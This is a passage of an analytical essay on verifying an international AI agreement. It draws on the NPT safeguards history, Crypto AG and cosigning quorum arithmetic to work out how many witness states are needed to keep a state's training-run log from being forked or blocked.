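In the 1960s, a dispute over whether members of a bloc could vouch for one another nearly kept inspections out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make them, and someone had to verify that they kept the promise. The candidates were the IAEA, whose members included both superpowers, and Euratom, the nuclear agency of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had its own inspectors.

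The first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in August 1965, called for IAEA safeguards or "equivalent" ones, which meant Euratom's. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet negotiator, recounts in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the Soviet delegation objected that West Germany and its partners would be monitoring themselves. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told President Johnson in December 1966 that Moscow would not accept American allies inspecting one another. Another official warned that other blocs would copy the arrangement and set up a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom".

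West Germany and Italy opposed IAEA inspectors, some of whom could be Soviet nationals, according to *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* by the American negotiator Bunn (2006). Hughes (1967) told the State Department in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* that Moscow was still insisting in April 1967 that the treaty's safeguards article mention only the IAEA.

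An American official had meanwhile suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Timerbaev made this possible by proposing that countries conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. Neither delegation had permission to agree to this, so each sent the text home as the other side's draft. In October 1967 the American diplomat Schaetzel accepted the "Soviet" draft in a note to a Euratom commissioner, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Schaetzel, 1967). The superpowers presented the agreed text in January 1968.

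Moscow's objection was partly self-serving. The Soviets mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and they refused inspections of their own civilian plants. But the objection applies equally well to witnesses. If only a state's allies cosign its log, its rivals have little reason to believe those allies.

Allied witnesses could still be useful under a similar compromise. A's allies could run a common witness that counts as one unit and publishes everything it signs, and an outside inspectorate could check that record against the checkpoints other states hold. Members of a bloc may also have their own reasons to watch each other. Timerbaev writes that Moscow expected France, Belgium and the Netherlands to be interested in controlling West Germany's nuclear activity, because they did not want it to have the bomb either. An ally of A might similarly fear a secret training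 run that would leave it dependent on A.

### Crypto AG and the risks of a neutral witness

The neutrality that seems to make a state a natural choice of witness also makes it useful to spies. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made encryption machines for governments. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes the company's secret history. American intelligence first used the company with the consent of its Swedish owner. In 1970 American and West German intelligence became joint owners, and the Germans stayed until the end of 1993. The company exported machines with encryption weak enough to break. Its customers included some 120 countries, among them Iran, India and Pakistan, according to SecurityWeek.

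Switzerland's foreign intelligence service began to learn the truth about the company in autumn 1993 but kept it from the country's political leaders. In 1994 and 1995, the Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned the company and had to give up, even though the intelligence service knew. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reported that the service later worked with the Americans to gather information about foreign countries. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

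N's ministers could therefore promise in good faith that nobody directs their witness, even if A's intelligence service secretly owned the firm that built it. N's own intelligence service might even know about the ownership. GPDel notes that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign services a reason to operate behind them. Similarly, a forged signature would be more useful to a secret owner of N's supplier because C trusts N.

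The Swiss government itself apparently never received weak machines. GPDel considers it important that Swiss experts could examine the machines or even influence their design, and thinks this is possible only when a supplier develops and makes them in Switzerland. N could likewise build its own witness and let engineers from both A and B examine it. The comparison is limited because Crypto AG's customers could use a weak machine for years without noticing anything, while a witness that signs both sides of a fork leaves two contradictory signatures.

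A could also openly pressure N, especially if N depends on A for chips or military protection. Even allies can face such pressure. According to Timerbaev, Washington said during the Euratom dispute that it had stopped a shipment West Germany's nuclear plants needed to keep running.

N would probably find it easier to give in by not signing than by double-signing, because silence leaves no proof. Drafters should therefore expect a neutral state under pressure to stop signing more often than it helps with a fork. A sealed device that refuses to sign conflicting checkpoints would strengthen N's position, since N's ministers could truthfully tell A that they couldn't double-sign.

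### Why a rival is hard to recruit

B's advantage as a witness is that A would have to pay it more than anyone else to double-sign. A witness should accept a bribe only if it covers three costs:

```
lowest price = harm from what A is hiding
             + value of exposing A
             + chance of discovery × penalty
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiding a training run is worth 10 to A, and that a double-signer has a 20% chance of being discovered and facing a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 4. F expects harm of only 1 from A's training run and would gain nothing by exposing it, so F would need at least 5 from A to double-sign, which is less than the secret is worth to A. B expects harm of 8 and values the chance to expose A at 3, so B would need at least 15, which is more than the secret is worth. B would need more than F because A's gain is largely B's loss.

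C can use this by requiring B's signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues let each user decide which witnesses to require. They also suggest that certificate log operators, which must be independent organisations, could witness each other's logs. Rival states would do much the same, with stronger reasons to look for mistakes.

### When rivals keep each other's secrets

However, rivals sometimes hide things together. For two years during the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American intelligence knew by the winter of 1951–52, when it described a "de facto air war" and reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the conflict. The fighting became public in the early 1990s, through interviews with former Soviet pilots and access to Soviet archives. Declassified American documents later showed that US officials had actively kept the secret too (Arbitter, 2020,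 *Book Review*).

The political scientist Austin Carson attributes this to a shared fear of a larger war. If the American public had known, it might have demanded retaliation, so secrecy helped both governments keep the war limited. He set out the theory in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and extended it to other wars in his book *Secret Wars*. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of the book, points out that Carson mostly uses "collusion" to mean tacit cooperation without an explicit deal.

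B might similarly learn from its spies that A had logged a forbidden training run as chatbot traffic, and say nothing. Going public could force B's government to abandon the agreement or even attack A's data centres. B could keep cosigning A's checkpoints without breaking any rule, because cosigning them does not mean vouching for the entries. The Korean case is good evidence that rivals may stay silent in this way, but weaker evidence that they would double-sign, which requires a deliberate act and gives the other side lasting proof of it.

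Winter-Levy adds that satellite images, smartphones and independent investigators have made covert action harder to hide. These tools and investigators may be less effective at exposing a training run, which happens indoors and can look like ordinary computing from outside.

A and B might also strike an explicit bargain in which each signs both sides of the other's fork. Suppose each values its own hidden training run at 10. Neither can expose the other without exposing itself, so the value of exposure no longer counts, and each loses the harm from the other's run plus the expected penalty of 4. If that harm is 8, each would lose 12 to gain 10, and the bargain would fail. Both would come out ahead if the harm were 3, because each would then lose only 7. Such a bargain is therefore most likely when both governments want to escape the limits more than they fear each other. Third countries would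 bear much of the risk, so they need a witness from outside both camps.

Finally, A could steal B's witness key instead of asking for B's help. A could then put B's signature on a false branch and show it to C, who would find it especially convincing. If someone later discovered the fork, B would appear to have double-signed. If B publishes every checkpoint it cosigns, C can check B's published record and see that the false checkpoint is missing. But as with a theft of A's key, nobody could be sure that a thief had signed.

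### How comparing checkpoints exposes a double-signer

F's double-signing is exposed once someone who has R6 compares copies with someone who has R6′. Both copies carry F's signature, so they are evidence against F as well as A, unless a stolen key or an excused restart explains them.

Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that users can rule out split views only if they know which checkpoints other users have seen. Researchers had designed systems for this, but the paper found that hardly anyone had deployed them, partly because they required changes to internet infrastructure or communication among many participants. A few dozen governments could compare checkpoints much more easily.

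Suppose 20 governments receive A's checkpoints, and each day each one compares its copy with that of another government chosen at random. If A deceives only one government, that government discovers the fork in its first comparison. If A shows one version to ten governments and another to the other ten, each comparison has a 9 in 19 chance of pairing two governments with the same version. The chance that all 20 comparisons on the first day miss the fork is about one in three million.

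Witnesses have to compare copies across political blocs. If A shows one version to its allies and another to everyone else, the allies will find nothing by comparing copies among themselves. A then has to keep extending both versions for as long as the agreement lasts, because a government that has accepted R6′ will reject any later checkpoint that does not extend it. One comparison between the two groups can reveal the fork at any time.

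C and a fourth country can compare their copies without help from A or B, so they can also catch a fork that the two rivals have agreed to hide. The simplest method is for every government to post on the public board the checkpoints it receives. Each should post the copy that A sent it, since repeating what is already on the board would hide any difference.

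## How many witnesses are needed, and from which blocs

Comparing checkpoints exposes a fork only after A has made it. A strict enough acceptance rule can prevent A from getting both branches filed. But the more cosignatures the rule requires, the fewer states it takes to block an honest log by withholding theirs. The panel of witnesses has to be large enough to guard against both forks and blocking.

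### Counting the signatures

Let n be the number of witnesses and q the number of cosignatures a checkpoint needs. Up to d of the witnesses may double-sign for the log owner, and up to w may withhold. Each witness counts as one independent unit.

To file both branches of a fork, A needs q signatures on each, or 2q in total. A can collect at most one signature from each of the n − d honest witnesses and two from each of the d double-signers, or n + d in total. If 2q is larger than n + d, at least one branch will have fewer than q signatures.

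If w witnesses withhold, an honest log can collect only n − w signatures, so q must not be larger than that.

```
A cannot file both branches:    2q > n + d
An honest log keeps working:     q ≤ n − w
Both hold for some q only if:    n ≥ 2w + d + 1
```

The last line follows from the other two. Since q is at most n − w and 2q must exceed n + d, 2n − 2w must also exceed n + d. When n is large enough, setting q to n − w satisfies both conditions.

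Each state that may withhold its signature adds two seats to the panel, while each state that may double-sign adds only one. If another of A's allies joins, raising q, the number of signatures required, by one cancels its signature. An honest log can still reach the higher q because the ally always signs for A. If another state that may withhold joins, q must also rise, because A could trick that state into signing one branch of a fork. But that state may not sign an honest log, so the panel also needs another dependable witness.

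Computer scientists usually assume that the same faulty group may both lie and fall silent. With w = d = f, the formula gives the familiar result of 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures. Syta and colleagues apply it to a group of more than 3,000 witnesses, which could withstand 1,000 colluding members. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same threshold by showing that any two sets of 2f + 1 witnesses out of 3f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is honest.

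Brazitikos and Zikas, in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, separate participants that lie from those that only lose messages. They report that with a liars and m participants that lose messages, agreement is possible only if n is greater than 3a + 2m. The cosigning formula gives the same number if the liars may also stay silent, so that d = a and w = a + m. Agreement is harder than cosigning, so the match supports the formula but does not prove it.

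### Eight or nine of Sigsum's fifteen

Möller's objection to requiring eight of the 15 ArmoredWitness devices follows from the same arithmetic. One compromised device can sign both branches, which raises the number of available signatures, n + d, to 16. Two branches need eight each, so a fork can succeed.

With 15 devices, a threshold of nine prevents two conflicting branches of the log from both gathering enough signatures, because together they would need 18. The threshold still holds if two devices are compromised and sign both branches, which raises the total available to 17, but it fails if three are. The log would keep working with up to six devices offline. This calculation wrongly assumes that the devices are independent.

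Dahlberg pointed out in the same exchange that his threshold of eight was for users checking a release, and that a monitor should behave differently. A stricter monitor can make up for a more lenient user. If the user requires eight signatures and the monitor nine, an attacker needs 17 signatures to show them different branches, but only 16 are available.

### Three allies, three rivals and four neutrals

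Suppose three of A's allies might double-sign for it, and three states in the rival bloc, including B, might withhold their signatures. With d = 3 and w = 3, the formula requires ten witnesses, so the other four must be neutral. The threshold is seven. A fork would need 14 signatures, seven for each version, and A could collect at most 13. An honest log can still get seven if all three rival states withhold.

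While the rival bloc withholds its signatures, the seven required must come from the three allies and all four neutrals, so any one neutral can stop A's log. A state that wants to block the log then only has to pressure the weakest neutral.

Ordinary outages would also cause trouble. If each of the seven is online 99% of the time and their outages are independent, about one hourly checkpoint in 15 will miss a signature on the first attempt. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly argue that if f of 3f + 1 witnesses ignore requests, every honest witness would have to be online all the time, which they consider unrealistic.

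Tolerating one silent neutral as well raises w to four, and the formula then requires 12 witnesses. Eleven are not enough, because q would have to be eight to prevent a fork and only seven witnesses would be left to sign. With 12 witnesses and a threshold of eight, the allies and six neutrals can supply nine signatures, one more than the log needs. About one checkpoint in 290 would then fall short of eight signatures on the first attempt.

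| What may go wrong | n | q | Neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three allies double-sign and three rivals withhold | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| One neutral also falls silent | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| One neutral may either fall silent or double-sign | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Two neutrals fall silent | 14 | 9 | 8 |

These numbers assume that A's allies never withhold their signatures from A. If all three might, w would be six and the panel would need 16 members. If the rival bloc boycotted the ten-member panel, even one ally breaking with A could stall it, because only six witnesses would still be signing.

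It may be hard to find six or eight governments that both sides accept as neutral. Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, in *Consistency-or-Die*, describe a similar shortage in messaging apps, which need to show every user the same list of encryption keys. They say current proposals rely on outside committees of 10 to 50 members, small enough for a powerful attacker to corrupt. They propose drawing a new committee from all users for each update and keeping its members secret until they sign, so an attacker doesn't know whom to target.

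A lottery works much less well with a few dozen governments than with the users of a messaging app. An app can draw large committees from as many as a billion users, so the share of dishonest members will usually be close to their share of all users. Suppose instead that 30 states take part, nine of them allies of A, and each checkpoint gets ten witnesses chosen at random. About a third of the draws would include at least four allies. Four allies can sign both branches of a fork, and each branch then needs only three of the other six witnesses to reach a threshold of seven. With a new draw every hour, A could expect such a draw about every three hours.

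### Two states on their own

If no one else supplies witnesses, the panel for A's log consists of B's witness and A's own, which will sign anything A wants. With d = 1 and w = 1, the formula requires four witnesses, not two. No counting rule can fix this, because if one signature is enough, A's witness can sign both branches, and if two are required, B can block the log.

Adding one neutral state, N, is not enough. A's own witness adds no assurance, so only the signatures of B and N count. If the rule accepts either signature, A can fork its log and send one branch to B and the other to N. If the rule requires both, B regains its veto. If it requires only N's, B has no veto, but N could block the log or help A fork it.

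With two neutrals, the rule can require signatures from any two of the three witnesses, B and the neutrals. To fork the log, A would need two signatures on each version, or four in total, but three honest witnesses can supply only three because each signs only one version. If B refuses to sign, the neutrals' signatures are enough, but both must sign. A and B therefore need at least two outside states for a counting rule that prevents a fork by A and still works if B boycotts.

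### Rules about who must sign

A rule can also specify whose signatures a checkpoint needs. Syta and colleagues suggest that a verifier could give witnesses different weights or sort them into groups. The table compares several such rules for the ten-state panel.

| A checkpoint needs | A can fork its log if | An honest log stops if |
|---|---|---|
| any seven signatures | four witnesses double-sign | four witnesses withhold |
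| B's signature | B double-signs | B withholds |
| one signature from each bloc and one from a neutral | nobody double-signs | all the members of one group withhold |
| two of three rivals and three of four neutrals | one rival and two neutrals double-sign | two rivals or two neutrals withhold |
| B's signature or those of three neutrals | nobody double-signs | B and two neutrals withhold |
| four points, with two for B and one for each neutral | B or two neutrals double-sign | B and one neutral, or three neutrals, withhold |

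Making B's signature mandatory gives the strongest protection against a fork. An honest B signs only one branch, so A cannot file the other even if all nine other witnesses help. But the same requirement necessarily lets B block an honest log by itself. How much that harms A depends on how the agreement treats missing signatures.

Requiring one signature from each group does little to protect against a fork. A can send one branch to B, one neutral and one ally, and the other branch to a different member of each group. All six witnesses would sign honestly. Requiring a majority within each group fixes this, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. B also can no longer block the log alone, although two members of its bloc together still could.

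A compromise that accepts either B's signature or those of three neutrals has the same flaw, because A can send one branch to B and the other to the neutrals, and no witness sees both. Giving B's signature extra weight is a safer way to make it valuable but not essential. If B's signature is worth two points, each neutral's is worth one, and a checkpoint needs four, then two neutrals are enough when B signs, but all four must sign when it does not. Under this rule, one dishonest neutral cannot help A file a fork, though a dishonest B could.

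The rule can also depend on how a state wants to use the checkpoint. Syta and colleagues suggest that a device might apply one rule to software updates it installs automatically and another to updates the user requested. An AI agreement could accept any seven signatures for routine filings, but also require B's signature before A can use a checkpoint to answer an accusation. B could then deny A a useful piece of evidence by withholding its signature, but it could not stop the log.

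### Listing which states might act together

The general theory behind such rules comes from work on joint computation by parties that do not trust one another. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the maximum number of dishonest parties with an adversary structure, a list of the groups that might misbehave together. They proved that secure computation is possible if and only if no three groups on the list cover all the parties. If any f parties might collude, n must again be at least 3f + 1.

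For cosigning, it is more useful to list the groups that may withhold separately from those that may double-sign. Suppose one group withholds on Monday and another on Tuesday. To keep the log working, the rule must accept the signatures of everyone outside Monday's group as sufficient, and likewise for Tuesday's. Witnesses in neither group are in both accepted sets, so if all of them might double-sign together, A can file a fork. A rule can therefore keep the log working and prevent forks only if no two withholding groups and one double-signing group together cover the whole panel. This version is deduced from the quorum conditions in the literature and is not a theorem of Hirt and Maurer's.

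In the ten-state example, the only group that may withhold is the rival bloc, and the only group that may double-sign is A's allies. The rival bloc counts twice but is the same three states both times, so the groups cover only six states. One neutral outside them is enough, provided its signature is mandatory. The savings continue when neutrals may fail too:

| What one neutral may do | Neutrals under a counting rule | Neutrals when the rule names them |
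|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 4 | 1, which must sign |
| Fall silent | 6 | 3, of which any 2 must sign |
| Fall silent or double-sign | 7 | 4, of which any 3 must sign |

The counting rule needs more neutrals because it allows for any three of the ten witnesses withholding, not just the rivals. This helps if the drafters have misjudged the blocs. For example, if A bribes one neutral but its formal allies are all honest, a rule that requires two of three neutrals fails. The bribed neutral can sign both branches, and the other two can each sign a different branch, so both branches get two neutral signatures. The 12-member panel with a threshold of eight still works in this case because it tolerates any three double-signers.

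Formulas for rules that count witnesses do not always carry over to rules that list specific sets of witnesses. Brazitikos and Zikas show that, at least for joint computation, the conditions become much more complicated when some parties lie and others lose messages. Drafters should therefore test a proposed cosigning rule case by case. Ten witnesses form only 1,024 possible sets, so a computer can check every pair of acceptable sets almost instantly.

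### How a public board reduces the number

The requirement is weaker if the parties have a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to all of them, and accept a negligible chance of error. Secure computation is then possible as long as no two groups on the list together include every party, according to Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*.

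A public board could act as the broadcast channel for cosigning. A would have to post every checkpoint there, and an honest witness would sign only a checkpoint that is on the board and consistent with all of A's earlier posts. Once A had posted one branch, only double-signers would sign the other. The rule would therefore need d + 1 signatures, so that at least one comes from an honest witness, and the panel would need w + d + 1 members. With three allies, three rivals and one neutral that may fall silent, the number of witnesses drops from 12 to eight, and the threshold from eight to four.

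These savings depend on the board showing every witness the same thing. If it shows one branch to some witnesses and the other to the rest, a threshold of four offers almost no protection. If the parties can find 12 witnesses, they would do better to keep the higher threshold and use the board as a second safeguard.

### When each government sets its own rule

C may not want to accept the panel's rule. It might trust A's checkpoints only if B has signed them, while a fourth country trusts any three neutrals. Each rule may suit the government that chose it, but the two rules share no witnesses, so A could show each country a different branch.

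*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) studies systems in which each party decides for itself which groups might fail together. An honest party is "wise" if its assumptions cover the failures that actually happen, and "naïve" if they do not. When the parties' rules overlap enough, wise parties never accept conflicting messages, but naïve ones might.

In one example, parties 4 and 5 out of six are dishonest, and party 4 sends out two versions of a message. Party 1 accepts one version after receiving it from parties 3, 4 and 5, and party 6 accepts the other after receiving it from parties 2, 4 and 5. Party 6 was naïve because it had allowed for party 1 and one other party being dishonest, but not for parties 4 and 5 together. Parties 1, 2 and 3 were wise, and they did not contradict one another because only party 1 accepted a message.

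When participants each choose whose votes to count, their lists can undermine each other unless they overlap heavily. The XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with the company Ripple, works this way. According to Cachin and Tackmann, early work suggested that any two lists should share at least 20% of their members. Later analyses raised this to more than 40% and then to at least 90%. The analysis that gave the 90% figure also found that the system could get stuck unless everyone used the same list.

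Cosigning is a simpler task, but it still needs a large overlap between witness lists. Suppose C and the fourth country each list ten witnesses and require seven signatures, and three of the witnesses they share may sign both branches of a forked log. If the lists share nine witnesses, each branch can get one signature from the witness unique to its list and six from the shared nine. The shared witnesses can supply exactly the 12 signatures needed, because three of them can sign twice. The lists would have to be identical to prevent a fork. If each country required eight signatures, the lists could differ in two places, but then only two witnesses could withhold their signatures without stopping the log.

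Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry all the way down* that personal rules survive more failures than a common rule can, but only for simple tasks. One such task is consistent broadcast, in which everyone who accepts a message accepts the same one, though some may accept nothing. If the parties must all reach a decision together, a suitable common rule can handle every failure that personal rules can.

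In one example with five parties, parties 3, 4 and 5 might fail together, or any one party might fail alone. No common rule can cover all these cases, because the group of three, party 1 and party 2 together make up the whole system. But party 1's own rule lets it rely on only itself and party 2, so it can still use consistent broadcast safely when the other three fail. Party 2 cannot, because each of its acceptable sets includes a party that has failed.

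Each government can decide for itself whether to believe a checkpoint, much as in consistent broadcast, so C can decline to believe one that lacks B's signature. But governments must decide jointly whether A has met its filing deadline, and personal rules don't offer the same advantage there. An agreement could therefore set one common rule for filing and let each government add its own requirements for relying on a checkpoint. If C requires B's signature in addition to the usual seven, C gains protection without weakening anyone else's.

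Changing the witnesses raises the same problem as personal lists, because some governments may still use the old panel after others have moved to the new one. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove their result for users who rely on the same witnesses, and leave changes of membership to future research. Replacing even one member of the ten-state panel is enough to allow a fork, because the old and new panels then have only nine witnesses in common.

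A handover checkpoint can close this gap. It would need seven signatures from the old panel and seven from the new one, with continuing members counting towards both. After that, the old panel's signatures would count only for checkpoints no larger than the handover checkpoint. The overlap within the old panel then ensures that any earlier filing is consistent with the handover checkpoint, and the overlap within the new panel ensures the same for any later filing. But four states in either panel could block a change of membership by withholding their signatures, so the drafters should decide in advance who will replace a witness that leaves.
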